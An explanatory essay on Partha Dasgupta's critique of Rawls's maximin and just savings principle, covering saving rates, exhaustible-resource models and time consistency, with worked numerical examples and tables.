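# Partha Dasgupta's critique of Rawlsian maximin and the just savings principle

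## What Rawls said about saving for later generations

In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1971) addressed how much a generation should save for those who come after it. A society that consumes everything it produces, apart from what it needs to keep its machines and buildings in repair, passes on only the wealth it inherited. If it invests in new machines, schooling and knowledge, it consumes less now and people born later live better. Philosophers and economists have argued over Rawls's answer ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* entry, his was the first systematic account of obligations to future people within a theory of justice.

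Partha Dasgupta, an economist of growth and natural resources, wrote about Rawls over several decades, from *On some problems arising from Professor Rawls' conception of distributive justice* (1974) to later essays on discounting. He asked how much a society would save, and how fast it would use up its resources, if it favoured its worst-off generation or if it followed Rawls's separate "just savings principle". He found both approaches unsatisfactory.

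### The original position and the worst off

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, derives principles of justice from a thought experiment he calls the original position. In it, people must agree on principles for the main institutions of their society without knowing their own class, talents, aims in life or generation. They do know the general facts of economics and psychology. Each wants as large a share as possible of liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and none will give up their own interests for the others. Because they cannot tell which principles would favour them, they cannot tailor the agreement to their own advantage, and Rawls counts whatever they would agree on as just.

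Rawls argues that people in the original position would put equal basic liberties first. The difference principle is one of the principles that come after, and it says that inequalities among contemporaries must benefit the least advantaged. For instance, entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled labourers only if cutting those prospects would leave the labourers even worse off, perhaps because firms would innovate less.

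Economists usually call this maximin, the rule that ranks outcomes by the well-being of whoever is worst off. Rawls avoided that name for his own principle and reserved it for a rule of choice under uncertainty, which is to take the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In his example, the worst outcomes of three options are a loss of $700, a loss of $800 and a gain of $500. Maximin selects the third, although its best outcome is a gain of only $800 and the other two could bring $1,200 or $1,400. He thought the rule reasonable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, has little to gain above the guaranteed minimum, and faces some outcomes that are hardly acceptable.

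The same rule can rank whole futures, with generations in place of individuals. The figures below come from *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio 2024), where they represent each generation's level of income and wealth. We treat them here as well-being and assume that history ends with the fourth generation.

| Path | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
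| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Saving | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 14 |

Maximin ranks the path without saving higher because its worst-off generation has 2 rather than 1. A plain sum ranks saving higher, and each further generation at the same levels would add another 3 to saving's advantage without changing the maximin ranking.

Maximin also ranks the paths 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 2, 9 equally, since the lowest figure in each is 2. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on, so it prefers the path that ends in 9. Rawls described this refinement, which he called the lexical difference principle, but expected it to matter little in practice. He thought that when the better off stand to gain a great deal, there will surely be some way to let the worst off gain too.

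Rawls relied on a similar expectation to answer a harder objection. If one option gives two people 0 and *n*, and another gives them 1/*n* and 1, maximin selects the second however large *n* becomes, so a vanishing benefit to one person outweighs an unlimited benefit to the other. Rawls conceded that this is irrational as a rule of choice when *n* is large enough. He defended the difference principle by arguing that real institutions do not present such choices, because the advantages of the better placed help to raise everyone else. That is at least arguable among contemporaries, but much less so between generations, since a small sacrifice by the first generation can bring large gains to all later ones and no institution can send any of the gain back.

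### The two answers Rawls rejected

Rawls takes up saving in section 44 of *A Theory of Justice*. He needed to say how much a society should save because the difference principle requires it to raise the minimum income of its poorest members as far as it can. How far it can raise that minimum depends on how much it must first set aside for the future.

Utilitarians would choose the rate of saving that yields the largest total well-being over all generations. Capital is productive, so consumption forgone today returns as greater consumption later. The future may also be very long, and future people far outnumber the living. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, concluded that a utilitarian society would save virtually everything. Rawls objected that utilitarianism may demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for later ones that are far better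 off. He thought that if it is wrong to offset one person's losses against another's gains among contemporaries, it is even harder to justify doing so between generations.

Economists usually soften the result by giving less weight to well-being the later it comes. Rawls rejected this as a first principle. People today may care less about the future, but people in the future will care less about today, and neither bias is a better guide than the other. He thought that discounting later well-being merely because it is later lets the living exploit their position in time. He accepted, however, that discounting can make a defective criterion less harmful in practice.

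Rawls declined to extend his own difference principle across time. The principle makes sense among contemporaries because the gains of the better off can help the poor through jobs, taxes and cheaper goods. But under the saving path the first generation is the worst off, as the table shows, and later generations cannot help earlier ones. In 1971 Rawls wrote that the principle is inapplicable to saving between generations and would seem to imply, if anything, "no saving at all".

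Rawls gives a stronger reason in the revised edition. He says that applying the difference principle across generations would lead either to no saving or to too little for everyone to exercise the equal liberties effectively. A society that starts out too poor to maintain working courts and schools would stay too poor. Because the theory ranks liberty above income, a rule about income that permanently blocked the liberties would defeat the theory's first principle.

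The early savers may still seem to suffer an injustice. Rawls cites the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who complained that later people profit from their predecessors' labour without bearing the same burden, and Kant, who found it disconcerting that only the last generation should live in the finished building. Rawls replies that the direction of time is a natural fact, neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns how institutions deal with it.

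### How the just savings principle works

The just savings principle is a separate rule for how much each generation owes its successors, and Rawls derives it, too, from the original position. The parties there know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one, so they cannot tell whether their society is poor or rich, agricultural or industrial.

Rawls saw that people who did not know which generation they belonged to would still not vote for saving. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and no decision the parties take now can alter that. The parties keep whatever their ancestors saved for them and get nothing back by saving themselves, so they do better by refusing to save, and they can work this out without knowing their place in the sequence. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma,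 in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, although all would do better if all cooperated. Ignorance of one's class works differently, because a principle chosen today will govern every class today, including the chooser's own, but cannot bind earlier generations.

Rawls could have avoided this problem by including representatives of every generation in the original position. He acknowledged in 1971 that the veil of ignorance alone would then solve it. But he wanted the original position to be a point of view that anyone can take up at any time by reasoning under its restrictions, and he thought a meeting of everyone who will ever live was too fanciful. Brandstedt also objects that the people at such a meeting would be bargaining over principles that determine which of them will ever exist.

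So Rawls changed the parties' motives. In the first edition, they represent family lines and care about at least their immediate descendants. They can then ask how much they would be willing to save at each level of wealth, assuming every other generation follows the same schedule. Rawls suggests they imagine themselves as fathers and balance what they would set aside for their sons against what they would feel entitled to claim from their own fathers. The fair saving rate at a given level of wealth is the one that seems right from both positions.

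Rawls gives no figures for the saving rate and says that precise limits on it are out of reach, at least for now. In the schedule he describes, poor societies save at a low rate, because saving hurts them more, and the rate rises as they grow richer. The parties would rule out very high rates early on, since each must be able to accept the schedule in good faith if their own society turns out to be poor. They would also rule out a rate of zero, except in special circumstances, because everyone gains when their predecessors have done their share. Rawls counts knowledge, culture and skills as capital, as well as factories.

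For Rawls, the duty to accumulate ends once just institutions are secure and everyone can exercise the basic liberties. Required net saving (the part of output that adds to wealth) then falls to zero, and each generation need only keep those institutions and their material base intact. Rawls insists that this final stage need not be one of great abundance, and that beyond some point wealth is more likely to be a hindrance. People may save more for some grand project, but justice does not require it. This is his greatest difference from the utilitarians, for whom a further gain to future generations is always a reason to save.

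The savings principle limits the difference principle. Each generation first sets aside what the schedule requires, then uses the rest to do the best it can for its own least advantaged members. The parties also set the schedule from the standpoint of the least advantaged in each generation, so the poor of one period are never asked for more than the poor of all periods would have agreed to.

### From family feeling to a rule for all generations

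Critics quickly objected to the family assumption. Arrow asked why Rawls admitted affection for one's children but not envy or loyalty to nation or tribe. He thought a theory of justice should examine the family, not build it into the premises. He added that if concern for the future rests solely on family ties, only people with children should bear the burden of saving, including the taxes that pay for schools. And parents who care more for themselves than for their children, and more for their children than for anyone later, will save much as if they discounted future well-being, which Rawls had condemned. The philosopher Jane English, whom Picchio quotes, complained that Rawls had made saving a premise of the theory when he needed to justify it.

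Rawls gave way in two steps. The revised edition, whose changes date from 1975, keeps the family lines and adds a second condition, that the parties must choose a principle they wish all earlier generations had followed. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he dropped the family lines and relied on the second condition alone. Picchio records that Rawls credited the idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and noted that English had reached it independently.

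The new condition removes the incentive to take from the past and give nothing to the future. A party who proposes to save nothing must now also want their ancestors to have saved nothing. In the table, members of the second generation would be choosing 2 over 3, and members of the third 2 over 5. Mutually disinterested people would reject this, so the argument no longer needs to assume that the parties care about their descendants. It does need the parties to assume that everyone complies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls moved the possibility that ancestors failed to save into a separate part of his theory, which deals with injustice and non-compliance. It lists Dasgupta, writing in 1994, among the critics of that move.

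The remaining problem is the first generation, which saves but inherits nothing from earlier savers. The parties might belong to it. If they reasoned by maximin, they would compare the 1 in the table with the 2 and refuse to save after all. Picchio argues that they should instead use the opposite rule, maximax, and choose the path with the best possible outcome, because they could gain a lot and the worst case is tolerable. Maximax is a surprising rule to find in Rawls's original position. Its use here also depends on the first savers having to save little, which Rawls intended, but he never specified how little.

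### Maximin across generations and just savings

Much of the economic literature on "Rawlsian" saving concerns maximin across generations, a rule Rawls declined to adopt. Arrow read him as arguing that maximin, properly interpreted, could determine the just rate of saving, and objected that this rate would most likely be zero. Rawls had reached nearly the same conclusion and had given it as his reason for not applying the difference principle to saving. Other economists, including Robert Solow, went on to study the rule in its own right. They had some reason to, since if people who do not know their class should guard against the worst, it is natural to ask why people who do not know their generation should not do the same. Rawls's reply depends on the details of who is in the original position and when.

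Rawls himself proposed the just savings principle, and economists had to model it before they could say what it implied. Dasgupta criticised both this principle and maximin across generations. The objection that a poor society would never save its way out of poverty applies only to maximin, because the just savings principle requires such a society to save until its institutions are just.

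## What maximin does to saving and to exhaustible resources

Rawls expected maximin across generations to mean little or no saving. *Discounting climate change* (Dasgupta, 2008) uses a simple model to show exactly when that happens. Annual output is a fixed proportion, *r*, of wealth, which includes machines, skills, knowledge and natural assets. The population stays constant, and whatever people do not consume adds to wealth.

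### How saving falls as inequality aversion rises

Dasgupta ranks futures by the sum of all generations' well-being, adjusted by two numbers. The time discount rate, δ, is the yearly rate at which the weight given to future well-being falls. Inequality aversion, η, is how fast the social value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar for the richer person counts half as much at η = 1, a quarter at η = 2 and less than a thousandth at η = 10.

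He illustrates the scale with two people who live on $360 and $36,000 a year. At η = 2, a 1% loss to the poorer person is as bad as a 50% loss to the richer one. At η = 3, it is as bad as a 93% loss, which would leave the richer person with $2,520. Under maximin, it is as bad as a loss that leaves the richer person with $356.40, the same amount the poorer person would have after losing 1%.

The best saving rate follows from a comparison between this year and next. A unit saved today returns 1 + *r* units next year. Next year's consumption counts for less because it comes later (at the rate δ) and because people will then be richer (at the rate η times the growth rate, *g*). Society should go on raising its saving until the return just makes up for both, which happens when *r* = δ + η*g*. Growth in this model equals *r* times the share of output saved, so the best share is approximately

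(*r* − δ) / (η*r*).

Dasgupta sets *r* at 4% a year and δ at 0.1% and obtains the saving rates in the table for η from 1 to 4. We added the growth and consumption figures, assuming an initial output of 100 and continuous growth.

| η | Share of output saved | Growth a year | Consumption now | Consumption in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3.9% | 3 | 124 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.95% | 51 | 360 |
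| 3 | 32% | 1.3% | 68 | 248 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.98% | 76 | 200 |
| No upper limit (maximin) | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |

Dasgupta calls the 97% saving rate absurd. People alive today would live on about 3% of what they produce, and it would take about 95 years for consumption to reach the 100 they could have had immediately. He concludes that η = 1 reflects very little concern for equality between generations, and he finds the rates for η between 2 and 4 far more palatable.

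As η rises without limit, net saving falls to zero. In the limit, no gain to a better-off generation can outweigh a loss to a worse-off one, and the ranking becomes maximin. Dasgupta notes that the American economist Robert Solow observed in 1974 that one interpretation of Rawls sets η at infinity.

An example of our own shows that even a little saving can violate maximin. Suppose a society starts with an output of 100 and saves 10% of its output every year, at the same 4% return. Consumption starts at 90 and grows by 0.4% a year, passing 100 after about 26 years and reaching about 200 after 200 years. Maximin still ranks constant consumption of 100 above this path, because the lowest consumption on this path is 90. A saving rate of 1% would fail too, since the first generation would consume 99. Leximin gives the same ranking, since there is no tie to break.

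The History of Economic Thought Website's *Intertemporal Justice* derives the saving rate of exactly zero by assuming no population growth or technical progress. A growing population has to invest enough to equip its new members as well as the old ones. Technical progress lowers the rate, because if later generations will be richer anyway, the first generation is the worst off and can raise the minimum by running down the capital it inherited.

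How damaging this is depends on the standard of living that an output of 100 provides. If it provides a comfortable life and secure institutions, Rawls's own savings schedule would also let the society stop growing there. If it leaves people hungry, every later generation will be hungry too.

### Capital and a resource that runs out

Constant consumption looks more attractive when the alternative is decline. In 1974 Dasgupta and the economist Geoffrey Heal, in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, and Solow, in *Intergenerational Equity and Exhaustible Resources*, studied economies that need a resource such as oil, of which there is only a fixed stock. In the version Solow solved, output is

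*K*^a *R*^b,

where *K* is the stock of capital and *R* is the amount of the resource used each year. An extra 1% of capital raises output by about *a*%, and an extra 1% of resource use raises it by about *b*%. Production is impossible without some of each. Total resource use over all time cannot exceed the initial stock, *S*, so yearly use must eventually dwindle towards zero. The economy can keep going only if it accumulates capital fast enough to make up for this.

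As resource use dwindles, each machine has less of the resource to use, so the return on further capital falls towards zero. The growth rule from the simpler model, *g* = (*r* − δ)/η, still holds at every moment, but *r* is now falling. With discounting, *r* eventually drops below δ, and from then on the best plan is for consumption to shrink. A lower discount rate postpones this decline but does not prevent it. Once *r* is close to zero, consumption falls by about δ/η a year without end. With η = 2, consumption then halves roughly every 70 years at a discount rate of 2% and roughly every 1,400 years at 0.1%.

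This happens even when a constant standard of living is possible. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, say that it offends our sense of justice. Discounting limited the demands on poorer early generations in the simpler economy, but in this one it leaves less for distant generations that are already worse off.

Solow showed that if *a* exceeds *b*, maximin selects a path on which every generation has the same positive consumption. On this path, society follows a rule that the economist John Hartwick later worked out, investing in new capital exactly the value of the resource it uses up. In this economy that value is the share *b* of output, which leaves the share 1 − *b* to consume. If output stays constant, so does investment, and capital grows by the same amount each year.

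It remains to check that the resource lasts. To hold output constant as capital grows, resource use must fall in proportion to *K*^(−a/b). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, each doubling of capital lets the economy produce the same output with an eighth of the resource. Adding up resource use as capital grows from its initial level to infinity gives a finite total only if *a*/*b* is greater than 1. Setting that total equal to *S* gives the highest consumption the society can maintain for ever:

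*C* = (1 − *b*) [(*a* − *b*)*S*]^(b/(1−b)) *K*^((a−b)/(1−b)),

where *K* is now the initial stock of capital. Net saving is still zero on this path, if wealth includes what is left in the ground, because the new capital only replaces the resource used up.

The formula also shows how initial poverty affects consumption. With the same values of *a* and *b*, the exponent on initial capital is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. A society that starts with a tenth of another's capital and the same resource stock therefore consumes about 40% less, and under maximin it does so permanently. Starting with a tenth of the resource instead would reduce its consumption by only about 23%. Mitra, Asheim and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model*, point out that on a path like Solow's, consuming less for a limited time can allow a uniform increase for everyone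 afterwards. Maximin rules this out because the people who consumed less would become the worst off.

Solow recommended maximin as a reasonable guide to planning over time with an exhaustible resource, since it lets early generations draw down the resource so long as they add enough capital to compensate their successors. But he objected that the rule needs an initial stock of capital large enough for a decent standard of living, and gives no reason why anyone should have accumulated that stock. He also thought its advice foolishly conservative for a society with a stable population and unlimited technical progress. His case for maximin is therefore strongest for a society that is already rich, depends on a finite resource and cannot count on new technology to replace it.

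### When maximin cannot choose

If *a* does not exceed *b*, no positive level of consumption can be sustained forever. Consumption may be high for centuries, but on every path it eventually falls below any given positive level, so its greatest lower bound is zero. As Mitra and colleagues observe, every path is therefore a maximin path, including one on which nobody produces or consumes anything. Under maximin, using the resource carefully ranks no higher than using it all up in a decade.

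The same thing happens when infinitely many generations share a cake that does not spoil and cannot grow. Equal shares would all be zero, and under any other division the slices shrink towards zero for later generations. Leximin doesn't help much, because it starts by comparing the worst-off generations, and if each slice is smaller than the one before, no generation is the worst off.

In their textbook *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* (1979), Dasgupta and Heal examined when constant consumption is possible. Hamilton (1995) credits Solow with proving that a highest constant path exists and the book's seventh chapter with elaborating the result. According to Mitra and colleagues, the book extends it to economies where capital can replace the resource more or less easily than in Solow's. The outcome depends on how easily capital can still replace the resource as resource use becomes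 very small relative to capital. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 in Solow's economy. If it stays above 1, constant positive consumption is feasible. If it stays below 1, each unit of the resource can yield only a limited amount of output, so a finite stock produces a finite total and consumption must eventually fall towards zero. At exactly 1, constant positive consumption is feasible only if capital's share of output exceeds the resource's, which is Solow's condition.

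In *The Theory of Exhaustible Resources*, a review of Dasgupta and Heal's book, Sinn (1981) reports that they used elementary thermodynamics to argue that the elasticity may well be below 1 in reality. Sinn found this more convincing than the mathematical convenience that favours Solow's case, and concluded that a resource-consuming economy with an elasticity below 1 needs technical progress to survive. If they are right and progress stops, maximin gives no guidance on how to share a dwindling stock in the economy where such guidance would be most useful.

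### Testing a principle in several economies

Dasgupta treats results like these as evidence about the ethical rules. He takes the method from Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch-American economist who studied how to rank endless sequences of consumption. In 1965 Koopmans warned against choosing an ethical objective without first asking which paths are feasible. In a passage that Mitra and colleagues quote, he wrote that doing so "may lead one to search for a nonexistent optimum", or to adopt one open to unanticipated objections.

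In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), Dasgupta calls it foolish to treat any ethical principle as sacrosanct in such problems. He recommends testing rival assumptions in several plausible economies, seeing how each would distribute well-being across generations, and consulting our intuitions before arguing over policy. The next table does this for the economies above. The middle column gives the rule favoured by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 added up well-being over all generations without discounting.

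| Economy | Sum with discounting | Sum without discounting | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant return above δ | Consumption grows for ever | Consumption grows for ever if η exceeds 1 | Consumption never grows |
| Capital and resource, *a* above *b* | Consumption eventually falls towards zero | Consumption grows for ever if η is high enough | Consumption stays constant |
| Capital and resource, *a* not above *b* | Consumption falls towards zero | No best path | All paths tie |
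| Cake | Consumption falls towards zero | No best path | All paths tie |

No column looks right in every row. Discounting gives a definite answer in each row, but in the second it lets consumption dwindle even when this is avoidable. Maximin does well in the second row if the society is already prosperous, but does poorly in the first row if the society is not.

One may object that these economies are too artificial to test anything. Nicholas Stern, whose 2006 review of climate change used δ = 0.1% and η = 1, complained that the 97% saving rate came from a very artificial model. Dasgupta agreed, but replied that large computer models do not show which assumption produces which result. He added that many people want their value judgments to hold in possible worlds as well as in the one we think we know. Rawls demanded less of the difference principle, which he defended partly by arguing that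 real institutions do not present the most extreme choices. But a poor society with productive investments to make is a realistic case, so maximin has trouble even under this weaker demand.

The test also works only if we can trust our reaction to the results. Someone convinced by Ramsey's argument could accept the 97% and say that we are uncomfortable with it because we are the generation that has to save. Dasgupta does not claim to have refuted this view. He compares his experiments to what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together.

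Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long responded to the same conflict by combining two of the rules. They rank futures by a weighted average of the discounted sum of well-being and the well-being of the worst-off generation. In the earlier four-generation example, saving produced 1, 3, 5, 5 and not saving produced 2, 2, 2, 2. If we ignore discounting, their criterion favours saving if the minimum receives less than six-sevenths of the weight. This gives the worst off special importance but not an absolute veto. Someone still has to choose the weight, and in an economy where every path's minimum is zero, the ranking depends only on the discounted sum.

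### Dasgupta's alternative

Dasgupta prefers to keep the sum of well-being, set δ close to zero and raise η. Like Rawls, he finds it hard to justify giving well-being less weight merely because it comes later. A rate of 2% a year, which he describes as routine in economics, gives people 35 years from now half the weight we give ourselves. The only reason for discounting he exempts from this criticism is the possibility of human extinction.

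Economists sometimes raise δ to spare poor early generations, and in a growing economy it has that effect. Dasgupta objects that a higher δ favours earlier generations regardless of whether they are poorer. If consumption is falling, it favours those who are already better off, and only a higher η favours the later, poorer generations. With δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption falling by 1% a year, an extra unit of consumption next year is worth about 2% more than one today.

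Dasgupta suggests values of η from 2 to 3, and perhaps higher. In his constant-return economy, these imply saving between a third and a half of output, which is still high by most countries' standards. He also cites an estimate of 2 to 4 from the behaviour of American consumers, and a figure of 2 that Stern derived in 1976 from British income tax rates. He does not rely on such evidence, because he doubts that even thoughtful households plan by the formula he uses for society.

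When δ is near zero, every question of fairness between rich and poor generations depends on η alone. Dasgupta concedes that this is "an awful lot of work for a single number". He says the only reason to keep η the same at every level of consumption is mathematical convenience, and suggests that economists try letting it rise as people grow richer. A poor society would then grow quickly out of poverty and slow down as it became rich.

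In the economy with a finite resource, whether a best path exists without discounting depends on the value at which η is fixed. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1 again, and δ at exactly zero, average consumption can grow no faster than time raised to the power 2/7, even under the best management. By our calculation, this is so slow that well-being's shortfall from its upper limit adds up to infinity on every path unless η exceeds 4.5. The undiscounted sum therefore does not determine a best path when η is 2 or 3. A δ of 0.1% would restore one, but consumption on that path eventually falls towards zero.

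## Whether generations would keep to a just savings plan

Maximin forbids net saving in a simple growing economy if each generation cares only about its own consumption. Rawls had assumed in 1971 that people care about their descendants too, and economists soon asked what maximin would recommend if they did. They wrote each generation's welfare as

U(own consumption) + βU(children's consumption),

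where U is the well-being that consumption brings and β is the weight, usually below 1, that parents give to their children's well-being. Saving can now raise the parents' own welfare, so even the worst-off generation may want to save.

### Why consumption alternates

Arrow worked out the answer in a second 1973 article, *Rawls's Principle of Just Saving*. Dasgupta took up the same question in two 1974 papers, *On Some Problems Arising from Professor Rawls' Conception of Distributive Justice* and *On Some Alternative Criteria for Justice Between Generations*. *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy* (Suga and Udagawa, 2007) sets out the model. Whatever a generation does not consume grows by a factor γ before the next generation inherits it. If βγ is no more than 1, the children gain too little from each unit saved to make saving worthwhile even for their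 parents, and maximin still selects zero net saving. If βγ is greater than 1, maximin selects a path on which consumption alternates forever between low and high levels.

Consumption alternates between generations because the first generation gains from saving only if its children consume the proceeds. The children therefore consume a lot and pass on only the wealth their parents started with, so the grandchildren start where the first generation did. If parents also care about their grandchildren's consumption, the cycle has three steps, and consumption rises twice before falling back.

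In our own example, U is the natural logarithm, β is 0.8, unconsumed wealth doubles between generations, and the first generation inherits 1. A generation that consumes half its wealth passes on as much as it inherited, so with zero net saving everyone consumes 0.5. Welfare is negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so figures closer to zero are better.

| Plan | Consumption, gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Welfare, gen. 1 | Gen. 2 |
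|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero net saving | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.248 | −1.248 |
| Maximin plan, kept | 0.417 | 0.667 | 0.417 | −1.200 | −1.106 |
| Maximin applied afresh by each generation | 0.417 | 0.486 | 0.567 | −1.453 | −1.175 |
| Nash equilibrium rule | 0.556 | 0.494 | 0.439 | −1.152 | −1.364 |

Under the maximin plan, the first generation leaves 0.583, which doubles to 1.167. The second generation consumes 0.667 and leaves 0.5, which doubles to 1, and the cycle begins again.

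Arrow doubted that this sawtooth "corresponds to any intuitive idea of justice" (quoted on the History of Economic Thought Website). But every generation in the table has higher welfare than it would with constant consumption, which is some reason to accept the sawtooth. Suga and Udagawa also derive it from egalitarian premises, mainly that a transfer from a better-off group of successive generations to a worse-off group is never a change for the worse, provided the givers remain better off. If a best path exists, and if a path that is better for every generation is better overall, only the sawtooth can be best. The unequal consumption is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears.

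### Why the second generation would change the plan

The more serious charge, which the History of Economic Thought Website attributes to both Arrow and Dasgupta, is that the plan is not time consistent. Later generations using the same criterion would not choose to continue it.

In our example, the second generation inherits wealth of 1.167. If it applies maximin to itself and its successors, it faces the first generation's problem with a sixth more wealth, so it consumes a sixth more than the first generation did. It therefore consumes 0.486, whereas the first generation had counted on it consuming 0.667. The first generation's welfare falls to −1.453, which is lower than if it had added nothing to wealth.

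The second generation breaks the plan by saving too much, not out of selfishness but because applying maximin afresh takes no account of its parents. Even if nothing the children do can harm parents who are already dead, parents who foresee what their children will do have no reason to make the sacrifice. The children also lose if the third generation starts afresh. They end up with −1.175 instead of the −1.106 they would have had by keeping to the plan.

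### Just saving as a Nash equilibrium

Dasgupta also interpreted just saving as a Nash equilibrium, a saving rule that is each generation's best choice if it expects the others to follow it too. Simmons (1975), in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, regards this as close to Rawls's analysis, in which the parties decide how much to save assuming that other generations will do their share. Such a rule is time consistent, because no generation can do better by being the only one to depart from it.

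In our economy, a generation that saves a share *s* of its wealth *k* consumes (1 − *s*)*k* and leaves its children 2*sk*. With logarithmic U, its best choice is *s* = β/(1 + β), or 44%, whatever share its children save. Keeping wealth constant would require saving 50%, so wealth shrinks by 11% a generation and halves in about six. The first generation is better off than it would be with zero net saving, but the second is already worse off.

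To see why the rule runs wealth down, suppose every generation consumed half its wealth. If parents saved one more unit, their children would have two more, but they would consume only one and save the other for the grandchildren, whose consumption does not enter the parents' welfare. The parents value the unit their children consume at 0.8, so they would rather consume the extra unit themselves. Under the maximin plan, the children would consume both units, which their parents would value at 1.6.

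The logarithm makes little difference. It corresponds to an η of 1, and for any other constant η we find exactly one constant saving share that is a Nash equilibrium, given by

*s*^η = βγ^(1−η)(1 − *s*).

Wealth shrinks under this rule whenever β(γ − 1) is less than 1. Arrow's condition for saving was only that βγ exceed 1, so in some economies, including ours, maximin requires saving while the Nash rule reduces wealth.

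Simmons reports that Dasgupta's rule may also fail to be Pareto efficient, meaning that another path could make some generations better off and none worse off. In our example, suppose the first generation consumes 0.5 instead of the 0.556 the rule gives it, and the second consumes 0.605, leaving the third what it would have inherited under the rule. The first generation's welfare rises from −1.152 to −1.095 and the second's from −1.364 to −1.161, while no other generation's changes. The first generation won't save more on its own, because the second, following the rule, would consume only 56% of the extra wealth.

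In Dasgupta's model of just saving, later generations would abandon the plan that maximizes the lowest welfare, and the rule they would keep can waste opportunities and impoverish their descendants.

### A rule agreed in advance

A Rawlsian can answer that the second generation is not entitled to start the plan again. As Arrow noted in his review of Rawls's book, the principles of justice apply to the choice of institutions, not to each allocation separately. The parties agree on a saving schedule once, without knowing their generation, and the institutions they set up carry it out.

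This reply answers the charge of time inconsistency. Rawls wanted people to reach the same result whenever they entered the original position, so a principle that the second generation would reject there cannot be the right one. The sawtooth fails this test. Under it, a society with wealth of 1.167 should consume 0.667 if its predecessors began with 1, but 0.486 if it is the first generation. Rawls's schedule sets saving according to a society's level of wealth, so both societies would save the same share. The inconsistency is therefore an objection to maximin combined with family feeling, not to the just savings principle. The economists Brendon and Ellison propose a similar remedy for inconsistent macroeconomic policy, in which the policy is chosen without knowing when it will take effect.

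The Nash equilibrium problem is harder to dismiss, because people can agree that a schedule is just and still prefer to save less than it requires. How strongly they are tempted depends on the required saving rate. If every other generation in our example saves 50%, which keeps wealth intact, a generation that saves 44% gains as much as it would from a 0.6% rise in its own and its children's consumption. Fairly weak institutions might be enough to prevent that. If the schedule requires 60%, so that wealth grows by a fifth each generation, the gain from breaking it is equivalent to a rise of about 5%. The temptation is therefore stronger while wealth is being built up, which is when Rawls most needs people to save.

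Some institutions give each generation its own reason to comply. Brandstedt discusses the philosopher Joseph Heath's example of a pension scheme in which workers pay for the retired because they expect the next generation of workers to pay for them. Nobody has to pay back an earlier generation, and each generation gains as long as the scheme continues. Brandstedt accepts this for schemes that already exist, but points out that no comparable arrangement rewards people for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Much of the saving in Dasgupta's model also goes unrewarded, since its generations never overlap and children cannot reward or punish their parents.

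Rawls could also object to the model's aim, since he wanted saving to secure just institutions, not the highest possible minimum. On that view, a society that already has such institutions has much less reason to follow the sawtooth. But the Nash rule looks worse, because a society that loses 11% of its wealth each generation will eventually be unable to maintain those institutions.

Simmons proposed a rule that fits Rawls's final stage better and does not depend on family feeling. Each generation must pass on the productive potential it inherited, but may otherwise consume as much as it can. In our economy this means zero net saving. Simmons shows that the rule is time consistent, but consumption can fall sharply under it when there is an exhaustible resource. In his simulation of an approximate version, consumption falls from 736 to 355 over 75 years, although each generation passes on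 roughly equal potential. Potential here means what a generation could produce by using up the whole remaining resource at once, so it can stay constant while actual resource use and consumption fall. Simmons also finds that such paths are generally not Pareto efficient, so the rule does not eliminate the waste.

### Caring about all later generations

In 1978 the Argentine economist Guillermo Calvo objected to how Arrow and Dasgupta had modelled family feeling. In their model, parents care about their children's consumption but not about anything else that matters to those children. In Calvo's version, as the History of Economic Thought Website presents it, parents care about their children's whole welfare, which includes the grandchildren's, and so on. Each generation's welfare is then a discounted sum over that generation and all its descendants. Calvo proved that with these preferences,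 maximin has a time-consistent solution in a standard growth model.

The inconsistency disappears in our example too. The first generation would now choose to save 80% of its wealth, giving consumption of 0.2, 0.32, 0.51 and so on, growing by 60% a generation. The first generation is the worst off and likes this plan best, so no other plan can raise the minimum. The second generation would choose to continue the plan for the same reason. But the early generations consume very little, and maximin here gives the same plan as maximising a discounted sum from the first generation's point of view. Rawls rejected such a sum as a first principle.

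Calvo's change does not guarantee consistency in every economy either. Parents give more weight to near descendants than to distant ones, so the first generation may favour a plan that makes the second and third rich at the expense of the fourth and fifth. The third generation, whose children are the fourth, may then want to change the plan. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, allowed output to rise less or more than proportionally with wealth and found that the best plan may or may not be time consistent. Asheim (1988), in *Rawlsian Intergenerational Justice as a Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in a Resource Technology*, applied Calvo's kind of preferences to an economy with a nonrenewable resource and found that the maximin plan is inconsistent for some initial conditions.

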